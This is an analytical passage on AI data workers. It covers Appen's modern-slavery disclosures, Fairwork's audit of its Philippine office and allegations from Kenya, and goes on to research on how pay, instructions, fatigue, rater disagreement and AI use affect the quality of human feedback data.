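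Most penalties in data work differ from forced labour in that they threaten people with losing their job rather than trap them in it. A freelancer who fears suspension is insecure because the platform can do without them. The distinction is less clear for someone who moves to another country for an office job, depends on the employer for permission to stay, and discovers on arrival that the job consists of watching footage of killings.

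Many workers describe their situation as slavery. In an open letter to President Biden in May 2024, 97 Kenyan data workers wrote that their conditions "amount to modern day slavery". Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator, accused Meta and Sama of forced labour and human trafficking in a 2022 petition to a Kenyan court, and alleged that the recruiters had hidden what the job involved. The full title of *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) refers instead to "an Era of Digital Apartheid". Mophat Okinyi and James Oyange, organisers from the African Content Moderators Union, are among its authors.

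The argument for the stronger word is that formal consent means little when a recruiter hides the nature of the job, unemployment is high, and people who complain fear being blacklisted across the industry. These conditions can reinforce one another, so judging each separately, as the table does, may understate how trapped a person is. The stronger word also attracts more attention than "insecure contract".

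Many data workers can leave, and some don't want to. American respondents valued flexible work from home, particularly those with disabilities or children, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. It would be odd to call them slaves. Using the term can also help companies, because a developer accused of slavery can truthfully deny it without ever discussing the time limits it sets. Even specialists blur the distinction between forced labour and poor working conditions. Thomson Reuters files Runyon's article *Human layer of AI* under forced labour, but the article lists unstable pay, pressure to work overtime, harmful content and weak complaints procedures, none of which is necessarily forced labour.

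The narrow legal meaning determines what a developer must report under Australia's act. If a vendor punishes missed targets with unpaid overtime, or recruits migrants under false job titles, the developer should report this in its statement. The developer need not report that workers spend eight unpaid hours a week waiting or are suspended without explanation, as long as they are free to leave.

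## What AI companies disclose about data workers

Appen, a data vendor listed on the Australian stock exchange, must publish a statement every year under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. Most companies can treat data work as a small part of what they buy, but Appen sells little else, so its statements are a good test of what a disclosure law can make a company reveal about data workers. Researchers and journalists have also looked at parts of its workforce, so readers can compare their findings with Appen's account.

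### Appen's statements

In its statement for 2024, Appen wrote that most of its supply chain consists of crowd workers, freelancers who label, translate and review data. It counted over a million of them in more than 200 countries and territories. Appen rated the risk of modern slavery as "relatively low", citing the nature and location of its suppliers, what it buys and the technical complexity of its business. It added that secure facilities and a highly qualified workforce reduce the risk.

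These reasons apply better to office staff than to freelancers, since a guarded building doesn't protect someone who labels pictures at home. Appen also used the Global Slavery Index to identify higher-risk offices, in the Philippines, China, India and possibly Vietnam, but it didn't describe a similar check on the countries where its freelancers live. The low rating may still be right, since freelancers can usually log off when they like, but Appen gave no evidence about freelancers to support it.

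Appen reported that it had "identified and addressed one instance of possible modern slavery" during the year. It did not say what had happened, in which country, whether the person affected was an employee or a freelancer, or what "addressed" meant for them. Reporting the instance was more candid than omitting it, but without these details nobody outside the company could check the report or learn from it.

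The statement contains no pay figures. It refers to Appen's *Crowd Code of Ethics*, in which the company promises to pay people fairly and to "strive to provide above minimum wage compensation", but the code gives no amounts either. Appen's main contractual measure is a requirement in its standard agreement that freelancers obey the laws against slavery and trafficking, even though those laws are meant to protect them.

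The law gives a company six months from the end of its financial year to submit a statement, according to the Federal Register of Legislation. Appen's financial year ended on 31 December 2024, so the deadline was 30 June 2025. Its chief executive signed the statement on 24 February 2026, almost eight months later. Appen missed the deadline by at least that long, unless this statement replaced an earlier version, which the law allows.

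On the same day, Appen's chief executive signed the statement for 2025, which repeated the previous year's text almost word for word. It added Singapore to the list of countries with subsidiaries and removed the sentence about a possible case of modern slavery. The statements for 2020 and 2021 said that Appen had found no cases, but the one for 2025 did not. The table compares the four statements.

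| Year covered | Signed | Deadline | Cases of modern slavery | Programme of checks on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 June 2021 | 30 June 2021 | None identified | To be formalised "over the next year" |
| 2021 | 24 August 2022 | 30 June 2022 | None identified | Appen "will look to develop" it |
| 2024 | 24 February 2026 | 30 June 2025 | One possible case | Among "future initiatives" |
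| 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Not mentioned | Among "future initiatives" |

The supplier programme has remained a plan for nearly five years. Appen has also kept other text that is out of date. It announced in both of its earlier statements that it had set up a new team to look after its freelancers "this year", which can't have been true in both. It has claimed a crowd of over a million in all four statements, even though it lost its large contract with Google in 2024. The figure probably counts everyone who has registered, including people who had no work.

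Appen's statements have also become less informative. The statement for 2021 is roughly twice as long as the one for 2024 and includes the goal of paying freelancers above the minimum wage in every market. In the statement for 2020, Appen wrote that freelancers "are not employed via an agency or other organisation". A year later it changed this to "usually not", and by 2024 it no longer said whether agencies employed them. A reader comparing the statements could guess that agencies now supply some of the workers, but not how many or where.

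Appen's statement for 2024 meets the act's requirements on paperwork better than those on workers. The grades below give credit for specific answers.

| What the act requires | What Appen provided for 2024 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the reporting company | Company name and role as head of the group | Met |
| Structure, operations and supply chains | Countries with subsidiaries, types of purchase and size of the crowd, but not where freelancers live, how many had work or who recruits them | Partly met |
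| Risks of modern slavery | Higher-risk countries for offices, but no specific risk to freelancers | Partly met |
| Actions, including due diligence and remedies | Policies, training, contract terms and a way to report concerns, but no audit results and no details of the one case | Partly met |
| How the company judges whether its actions work | A remark that foundations are in place and "more work remains" | Not met |
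| Consultation with companies it owns or controls | One leadership team for the whole group, which Appen consulted on its policy | Met |
| Approval by the governing body | Approval by the board | Met |

Appen's statement scores 4.5 out of 7, with one point for each requirement it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. It would score 7 if mentioning each topic were enough, because it has a paragraph on every one. However, the paragraph headed "Assessment of Effectiveness" does not describe any assessment.

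The registration process would not catch this, because the Attorney-General's Department, which runs the register, refuses non-compliant statements only if they lack proper approval or a signature.

### One Appen office in the Philippines

Fairwork examined Appen's office in Imus, near Manila, between September 2024 and October 2025 and gave it 4 out of 10. Appen employed about 1,400 data workers there when the assessment began. The researchers visited the site, read contracts and policies, surveyed 129 workers and interviewed 14. The survey respondents were volunteers and made up only about 9% of the workforce, so the percentages are a rough guide. Appen's management advertised the survey by email and on notice boards, but the researchers collected private contact details and paid people for their time.

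Fairwork awards up to two points for each of five principles, and a company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks evidence, so a missing point does not necessarily mean that the company has done anything wrong.

| Principle | Appen's points | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 of 2 | Pays above the minimum wage; not enough evidence of a living wage |
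| Conditions | 0 of 2 | Heavy pressure from targets; no paid leave in the first year |
| Contracts | 0 of 2 | No permanent contracts; periods without work or pay |
| Management | 2 of 2 | Rules against abuse and ways to appeal |
| Representation | 1 of 2 | A new workers' forum, but no union or collective bargaining |

Workers at Imus earned 16,222.73 pesos (about $278) a month before tax, including allowances for rice, laundry and clothing. That is about $1.60 an hour for an eight-hour day. Basic pay was 15% above the region's legal minimum, but 57% of those surveyed worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs, and only 5% never worried about it.

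Appen disputed Fairwork's scoring on the living wage. It argued that the benchmark, from the Philippine research foundation IBON, describes what a whole family needs, and that a family may have several earners. IBON told Fairwork to apply the figure to each worker because nobody can know how many people in a household earn. The disagreement is reasonable, and it shows why a claim to pay "fairly" means little without a number and a benchmark.

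Fairwork found that workers on some projects had to log eight hours of "tool time", which counts time spent active on the task and stops after two minutes of inactivity. Breaks that Appen described as paid were hard to take, because time away from the screen counted against the target. One woman said she and her colleagues moved each other's mouse so they could go to the toilet. About one in five workers surveyed struggled to meet their targets and had been reprimanded for it.

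When a client sent no work, Appen put workers on unpaid "mandatory time off". Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week, but one worker described being off for months. Nearly half of those surveyed had worked for Appen for three years or more, and the company offered none of them a permanent contract. Staff who had worked there for less than a year had no paid sick leave, and workers described making up sick days on their days off.

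Appen mentions none of this in its statements, and Australian law probably doesn't require it to, because Fairwork did not find forced labour. Appen could still be right to call the risk at its Philippine office minimal.

More surprisingly, Appen's 2024 statement also omits some changes that reflect well on the company. Fairwork lists 15 changes that Appen's local management made during the assessment. In November 2024, for instance, Appen started a programme for content moderators with ten extra days of paid leave a year, and set up a forum where workers could raise concerns in paid time. It later stopped using software that could monitor workers' screens, and removed a clause in its privacy notice about collecting data on union membership. Two of these measures fall within the year the statement covers, but Appen mentioned neither, although it signed the statement four months after Fairwork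 had finalised its score.

This weakens the argument that a company with good measures will always write about them. Whoever prepared the statement may not have known what managers in Imus had done, or may have just updated last year's file. A poor statement can therefore be a sign of careless reporting as well as poor treatment of workers.

Fairwork probably caused at least some of the 15 changes. Managers agreed to the forum during the researchers' visit and dropped the union clause after talking to the researchers. But the assessment did more to change rules and support services than to change the terms that cost most. Appen did not raise wages to the living wage benchmark, offer permanent contracts or give new staff paid leave, though its managers described the last two as near-term goals.

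Outside assessors can also give too much weight to written policy. Fairwork awarded Appen both points for fair management, partly because it had rules against retaliation and a new appeals procedure. But one long-serving worker told Fairwork's researchers that he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining. Retaliation can happen despite such policies, though his account alone doesn't prove that it did at Appen.

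The assessment covers employees in one building, so its score shows little about Appen's freelancers, who have no office, monthly salary or workers' forum. If Appen really has a million freelancers, there are about 700 of them for every data worker at Imus.

### Allegations from Kenya

In June 2025 an Australian television investigation, 7 News' *Australia* (2025), reported claims by freelancers in Nairobi that Appen had asked them to supply photographs of children for a few cents. Some of the workers it met had also labelled explicit material. The programme describes these as allegations of modern slavery, although on their own they do not amount to forced labour in the legal sense.

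Appen said in its reply that it had set a minimum base rate of $2.00 an hour in Kenya, compared with a legal minimum of $0.73. This $2.00 rate was missing from its statements. The programme asked how Appen could guarantee an hourly rate for work it pays for by the task, and said Appen was unable to explain.

When workers are paid by the task, their hourly rate depends on how long each task takes. At five cents a task, a worker who finishes one every 90 seconds earns $2.00 an hour. If each task takes three minutes, the rate is $1.00, and half an hour of unpaid searching for every hour of work reduces it to about 67 cents. Appen could publish a rate of $2.00 in good faith, based on its own estimate of the time, while workers who were slower or spent more time searching for tasks earned less than the legal minimum.

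Appen also said it requires informed consent for projects involving images, but gave the programme no details of how people consent. It deletes the images after delivery because the client owns them, so the people pictured cannot trace them through Appen's files. It refused to name its clients, citing confidentiality.

Appen denied locking a worker out of his account for speaking to the programme, and listed the dates on which he had logged in. The list has a gap from 25 March to 30 May 2025, so it doesn't settle whether he lost access for part of that time. But since Appen can list one freelancer's log-ins over eight months, it could presumably also calculate what its Kenyan workers earn for each hour they spend on the platform.

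In its reply, Appen mentions "delivery partners" that help to ensure workers receive the base rate. This suggests that Appen engages some of its workers through other companies, a subject its statements had stopped covering. Eight months later, Appen signed its statements for 2024 and 2025 without mentioning the base rate, the partners or the allegations.

In April 2025, when asked about moderators' working conditions, Appen (2025) wrote that it "does not engage in this type of content moderation work", although its Philippine office had started its programme for content moderators five months earlier. "This type" may refer to something narrower, such as moderating social media, and the same reply mentions counselling and extra leave for "rare cases involving sensitive content". But the first statement alone would mislead a reader about Appen's involvement in content moderation.

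Appen's account of pay shifts in a similar way. Appen used to describe pay above the minimum wage as a goal. In its April reply it stated this as fact, and in its code of ethics it describes such pay as something it strives for. Its later assurance to Silva about minimum wages was based on newly introduced pay rates, so some people may have been earning less before. An annual table of actual hourly earnings by country would replace all four statements.

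### What the large developers publish

Both annotation vendors and AI developers have declined to say who they work with. Appen would not name its clients, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which human annotation services they had used to develop their models, as Silva records. The public evidence is therefore largely developers' general supplier policies, which outsiders cannot connect to any particular vendor.

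Microsoft and Google publish annual reports on their supply chains, according to Johnston. Microsoft compares its practices with the German and Norwegian due diligence laws and the Australian, British and Canadian disclosure laws. Google says it based its supplier policies on international standards, including those of the International Labour Organisation, but does not go through individual laws. Johnston thinks both companies appear, at least in public, to be doing real due diligence.

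Johnston sees the main benefit in hardware, where checks by a cloud provider such as Microsoft can reduce the risk of forced labour in mining minerals for chips. These checks also benefit OpenAI and other developers that rent Microsoft's computers. But investigating a mine does not help people who label violent text, and Johnston warns that abuses on the software side need separate attention.

OpenAI has had a supplier code of conduct since October 2023, but Johnston points out that it does not define who counts as a supplier. It is therefore unclear whether the code covers an agency that recruits raters for one of OpenAI's vendors. OpenAI also did not report how it monitors suppliers or how many incidents it had dealt with in the past year. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the company enforces the code.

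In 2025, Johnston could not easily find a supplier code from Anthropic. The company's public commitments concerned harm from using AI, not from producing it. The public therefore had even less information about how Anthropic treats data workers than about how OpenAI does. This doesn't show that Anthropic treats them worse, since a private contract can contain stricter terms than a public code.

When Silva asked Amazon what its suppliers actually do, the company pointed to its supply chain standards, which apply to all its suppliers of goods and services and so should cover data vendors. The standards require safe working conditions and respect for workers but, like OpenAI's code, do not show whether suppliers comply.

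Microsoft has gone furthest in admitting the problem. It assessed human rights in its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers. Google has adopted guidelines for sourcing data work ethically. Silva considers both potentially good steps but argues that it is nearly impossible to judge whether they make a difference without information about vendors, working arrangements and oversight. Microsoft's assessment still shows that a developer can investigate labour risks beyond its hardware suppliers and discuss them publicly.

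Developers could often find out more about data workers than they publish, because several have invested in vendors, as Meta has in Scale AI. Google invested in Labelbox, which runs a platform for freelance data workers, and took a seat on its board in 2019. Microsoft has for years hosted its own system for distributing tasks, which connects directly to Appen and other vendors. Silva counts at least nine more data vendors with investment from large technology companies. Investors are better placed than journalists to ask for payroll records, though they don't automatically see them.

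### Three questions in a voluntary index

A voluntary index asks developers more directly about data workers than any of the disclosure laws does. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their main models. Three of the indicators concern people who produce data:

- the five largest sources, by volume, of new human-generated data;
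- the instructions that the developer gave for producing data from each source;
- how the workers were paid, where they were located and what labour protections they had.

A full answer to the last of these would include much of what is missing from Appen's statement, and answering the first fully would probably lead a developer to name its vendors. But the focus on volume could miss small, influential datasets, such as a few thousand medical comparisons by pharmacists. None of the definitions covers how long workers had for each judgment.

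The companies scored an average of 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall reflects changes in the test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the university centre that runs the index, the new edition set a higher bar for several indicators. It also included some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored lower than in 2024. Amazon lost only two points, OpenAI lost 14, and Meta lost 29, about half its previous total.

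A high overall score need not mean openness about labour, since a developer could refuse to answer all three labour indicators and still score 97 out of 100. In the 2024 edition, the use of human labour was one of the areas where companies disclosed the most new information, but several did so by stating that they used none. Such statements are useful, but they raise a company's transparency score without showing how data workers are treated.

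Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not, which cover rewards for finding security flaws and how long a company keeps users' data. Anthropic therefore did at least as well as OpenAI on all three labour indicators, although both may have scored zero on them.

Companies that wrote their own reports for the index generally scored much higher than those whose reports the researchers compiled. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own, while the researchers compiled Anthropic's. Each report covers one model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4, and newer models have since replaced them. If a developer changed vendors between models, its workers' conditions could have changed too.

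Competition for a good score seems to have had limited effect on the best-known companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being very open. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the view that professional buyers demand information more effectively than the public, though companies may also differ in how much they have to hide.

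### What gets a company to answer

The evidence about Appen suggests that the precision of a question matters more than whether the law compels an answer. Australian law required Appen to describe risks, and the company responded with general text. Journalists, who had no legal power over it, asked about pay in Kenya and received a figure. Fairwork asked for evidence on each of its standards and obtained wage figures exact to the centavo. The index's questions are also precise, but a developer can leave them unanswered and accept a lower score, and Amazon, Google and Meta have chosen to keep their vendors secret.

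Unlike the other methods, compulsory statements cover a company's whole business every year. Anyone comparing Appen's statements can see that it was still promising in 2026 something it had promised in 2021, or that a sentence about a possible case had been removed. Fairwork needed Appen's consent to enter the office and spent 13 months on an assessment covering about 1,400 workers. At that rate, one team would need centuries to assess a crowd of a million. Companies that agree to an assessment may also treat workers better than average, or at least be more confident about what the assessors will find.

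Fairwork is trying to rely less on vendors' goodwill by certifying the AI developers that hire them. Under its new scheme, a developer would map its data vendors, write Fairwork's standards into their contracts and undergo follow-up audits one to two years later, with public results. A vendor would then risk losing business if it refused to admit assessors. But the developer would first have to volunteer and let outsiders see which vendors it uses.

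## Working conditions and the quality of feedback data

Developers and their customers would have their own reasons to want better working conditions if those conditions also produced better oversight data. In experiments, clear instructions improve people's labels considerably, while higher pay has a smaller and less reliable effect. Most of the evidence comes from simple tasks such as labelling pictures, because few researchers have varied the conditions of people who compare AI answers.

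### What wrong labels cost

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, but random slips reverse 15% of all labels. Out of every 100 labels, 68 of the 80 that should favour A still do, and 3 of the 20 that should favour B are switched to A, so A's observed share falls to 71%.

The slips shrink A's lead over an even split from 30 percentage points to 21. The number of labels needed to detect a preference is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so the slips multiply it by (30/21)², or about 2. For an 80% chance of detecting the preference with a standard statistical test, a developer would need about 20 labels without the slips and about 42 with them. The developer could therefore pay up to twice as much per label for careful work and still break even, if the extra money removed the slips.

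Collecting more labels restores confidence that A is better, but it doesn't restore the size of the preference. Under the usual formula, the gap between A's and B's scores would be about a third smaller in a reward model trained on the 71% share than in one trained on the 80% share. A developer that knows the error rate can correct for this.

Systematic error is worse than random error. Suppose that B is the longer answer, and that 40% of labels come from hurried raters who always pick the longer one. The other 60% come from careful raters, who choose A 80% of the time, so A gets 48 labels in every 100 and the worse answer wins. With 100 labels this would look like a tie, and with 10,000 it would look like a clear preference for B. If 40% of labels had instead been flipped at random, A would still have led with 56%.

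### Pay and instructions

In two early experiments from 2009 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. But paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent payment per item.

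Later results are mixed. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues) found in randomised experiments on MTurk that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik) tested rates of up to double the US minimum wage with 225 people on Prolific, a platform with minimum pay rules. At the higher rates, fewer people dropped out and the work tended to be more accurate. But *Paying participants* (More, Burd and More, 2022) found no difference in data quality between paid and unpaid undergraduates.

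The most useful experiment compares the effects of pay and instructions. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people on Prolific to decide whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group received only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another received detailed rules, such as that a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable and a ramp must have a handrail. A third received an incomplete version of these rules. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

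| Change | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules instead of a general standard | 74.9% | 85.6% | 15% |
| Bonus for accuracy | 78.2% | 80.1% | 27% |

People with both the rules and the bonus reached 86.7%. Those with incomplete rules reached only 76.8%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the details in the rules.

Laux and colleagues measured accuracy against answers that one of the researchers had chosen by applying the detailed rules. Someone working from the general standard might reasonably think that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail, and that answer would count as an error. The experiment therefore shows that clear rules bring labels closer to what the rule-writer wants. A rule to check for drug interactions would help a rater with the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, but an equally clear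 rule to prefer the more detailed answer would produce the systematic error described above.

Clear rules also made the work easier. People who had them reported trouble with 14 images on average, compared with 18 under the general standard, and were more likely to say their instructions had helped a lot (56% against 43%). Laux and colleagues cite a survey in which people who label medical images named unclear instructions as the greatest cause of problems in their daily work. The American data workers studied by AWU-CWA and TechEquity complained of inadequate training and unclear measures of their performance.

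But better instructions can cost workers money. If they make each item take 15% longer and the payment per item stays the same, hourly pay falls by 13%. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people who label text with AI assistance, avoided this problem by aiming to pay $12 an hour and raising the payment when the estimated time turned out to be too low.

Pay may matter more through its effect on who does the work. In an experiment on Prolific, Aksoy and Nevo (2025) found that the rate offered changes who takes part, which can bias a sample. Data quality also differs between platforms. OConnel et al. (2025) checked responses for attention, time taken and consistency, and judged that 43% of 345 people on Prolific but only 10% of 354 on MTurk had given high-quality data. Prolific's pay rules might explain part of the gap, but the platforms also attract different people. *Are We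 The Baddies?* (2025) argues that researchers who complain about poor data share the blame for it and should treat participants more ethically.

### Time limits and fatigue

There is little evidence for the seemingly obvious claim that people make worse judgments when they have too little time. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, found that workers who spent longer were only slightly more accurate. Time spent correlated weakly with recall (0.23) and almost not at all with precision (0.04). However, these workers chose their own pace, and a slow worker may be either careful or distracted, so the study is weak evidence of what happens when a vendor imposes a time limit.

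Pressure can make people faster. In *Beyond monetary incentives* (2019), people who competed for prizes in timed contests took 4.7 seconds to find and label each name or other item in a tweet, while people without the time limit took 9.7 seconds. Some of the time saved may have been idle time, so the speed alone doesn't show that the labels got worse.

Fatigue is easier to detect in the data. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. They gave the same label to an average of 1.4 to 1.5 items in a row at the start, and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last batches. For two of the three, long runs of identical labels became more common in the same batches where agreement between them fell most steeply. They seem to have been labelling with little thought, although three people are too few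 to show how common this is.

Strain could change what raters prefer as well as how carefully they read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under sustained stress may start to reward different kinds of answer. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction. Agreement checks would not detect this shift, because the raters would still agree with one another. A vendor may also move people between labelling harmful material and comparing ordinary answers, so distress from one task could affect the other.

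Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. There is little public evidence of strain among people who rank answers, and the hypothesis is hard to test because preference datasets usually lack records of time on task, breaks, workload and what a rater saw earlier. A forty-second limit on comparing medical answers probably causes bad labels, but nobody has measured how many.

### Who the raters are and how often they disagree

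Careful people with plenty of time still disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public research datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person scored the same exchange of greetings between a user and a model at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

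In the dataset on harm, the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer that pooled everyone's ratings could therefore train a more permissive model than its more consistent raters would want. Part of the difference may be an artefact, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 will always look consistent. It is also unknown whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

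Better pay would probably not fix these inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation. Many people have no settled view on how good a greeting is, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Others interpret "helpful" differently, so one person looks for information and another for emotional support. Developers can reduce these problems more by improving the questions than by replacing the people who answer them.

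Expertise does not remove disagreement either. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, judged whether reports met specific rubric criteria. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.62. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts graded conversations for skills such as resolving conflict and reached only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of training together.

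The form of the question can improve the quality of feedback. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research reports, found that agreement between human and AI graders rose by about 20 percentage points when they marked each criterion as met or not met, without partial credit. The simpler scale loses some detail, but the paper found that partial credit added ambiguity without separating good reports from bad ones any better.

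More agreement between raters is not always better, though. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can reflect ambiguous questions or different values. It cites research in which the trained model's behaviour depended on the mix of raters and on how their disagreements were handled. The choice of raters therefore matters even if each of them is careful.

Developers also influence feedback data when they choose raters. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting labellers was agreement with its own researchers. This criterion helps find people who understand the task, but it also favours people who share the researchers' opinions.

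Paying workers for agreement can also reward shared mistakes. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* reports an experiment on MTurk in which workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their fellow workers' answers. This works well when most workers are right, but if most of them overlook the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the scheme rewards the others for overlooking it too.

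### Workers who use AI

Some data workers now use a chatbot to do their work. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid people on MTurk to summarise research abstracts. Using keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the figure doesn't apply to data work in general.

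Later measurements of AI use vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged AI use by 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk. Both groups were small, but the gap is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or that one person ran several accounts.

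The best evidence on how often online workers use AI in their submissions comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). It surveyed 2,500 workers about AI assistance, then observed it directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of their submissions on Prolific. AI assistance was rare and concentrated, and the researchers who had commissioned the work routinely approved AI-assisted submissions. Matching histories could miss people who used another chatbot, and people who cheat may be less willing to hand over their histories. Earlier estimates reviewed in the paper ranged from 0% to 35%.

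Buyers of data often don't know how it was produced. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Most relied on signs such as a typical AI style, and only five had used detection software. About 14% of the 44 kept the responses in their data without treating them differently.

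Developers use human judgments partly to test their automatic graders. If raters took those judgments from a model similar to the grader, the test means little, because any mistake the models share would look like agreement between people and machines. AI help can still produce correct labels, since a chatbot may know more about warfarin than a rater who has forty seconds to decide.

Vendors have started to punish contractors for using AI in their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors who help train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. Agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

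These audits can harm honest workers, because detection tools make mistakes and often contradict one another. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that a detector flags 400 of them but also flags 2% of the 9,500 who don't. Of the 590 people flagged, 190, or almost a third, would be honest workers. A vendor that dismissed everyone flagged would get somewhat cleaner data, but it would dismiss those 190 people unfairly.

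### When a model does the rating

Developers can also replace human raters openly. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than MTurk workers at classifying tweets and news articles. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price. Models have improved greatly since then, and developers now use them for judgments that once needed specialists.

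AI raters can match individual experts when scoring with detailed rubrics. In *FinResearchBench II*, AI models agreed with the analysts slightly more often (85%) than the analysts agreed with one another (81%). The AI rater in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other.

AI raters do less well at judging overall preferences. When *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared them with the majority view of three experts on 100 examples, the best one agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Performance also depends on the model and instructions. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced one or two human graders of students' answers with AI systems. The best systems preserved or increased agreement among the graders, but most combinations reduced it.

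Agreement between models is weaker evidence of rating quality than agreement between models and people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI raters agree more with one another but not with humans. In the experiment with building entrances, by contrast, detailed rules brought people closer to the reference answers. A developer that checked its AI raters only against each other could think it had fixed their errors when it had only made them more consistent.

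Human judgment is becoming a smaller part of oversight data, but it may be no less important. If a developer once bought a million comparisons and now buys 2,000 expert judgments to test an AI rater, each mistake matters much more. The developer can also afford to pay those experts properly and give them time. The people who supplied the other 998,000 comparisons would lose the work and would not benefit from better conditions for the experts.

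### What an outsider would need to know

A hospital or auditor judging a set of human feedback would need at least the six kinds of information in the table. Some of it would also help someone concerned about the workers.

| Information | What it would show about the data | Does it bear on workers' welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What raters took "better" or "harmful" to mean | Partly; clear instructions make the work easier |
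| Selection of raters | Whose judgments the data contains and what they knew about the subject | Little, apart from unpaid entry tests |
| Time per item, both allowed and used | Whether raters could check the facts | Yes; it also affects pressure and real hourly pay |
| Agreement, including repeat ratings by the same person | How noisy or contested the judgments are | No |
| Checks by experts or hidden test questions | Whether anyone looks for errors, and how many they find | Partly; a failed check can cost a worker pay or an account |
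| AI use, both permitted and detected | How much of the feedback is really human | Little, except for people wrongly accused |

Time per item is the only record that clearly serves both purposes, but even it needs care. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers about tasks that reject the fastest and slowest submissions. One of the possible reactions it listed was doing something else for a while so that the task seemed to take longer. A record of active time would be harder to fake, but it would require closer surveillance of the kind that workers at Appen's Philippine office found oppressive.

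The list leaves out most of what matters to workers, such as wages, contracts, unpaid waiting and protection from retaliation. The evidence that these affect data quality is too weak to justify including them for that reason alone. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right, records of breaks, workload and exposure to harmful material would belong both on this list and on one based on workers' interests.

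Written descriptions also have limits. Shen and colleagues point out that an auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge how well the data represents a group of people.

No known study has tested whether a legal duty to disclose working conditions improves the quality of feedback data. The experiments on pay and instructions changed the work itself rather than requiring a company to describe it. A vendor could test the effect of disclosure directly by randomly choosing some projects whose working conditions it would publish, then asking qualified people who don't know which projects those are to re-evaluate a sample of the labels.

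### The case for leaving checks to developers

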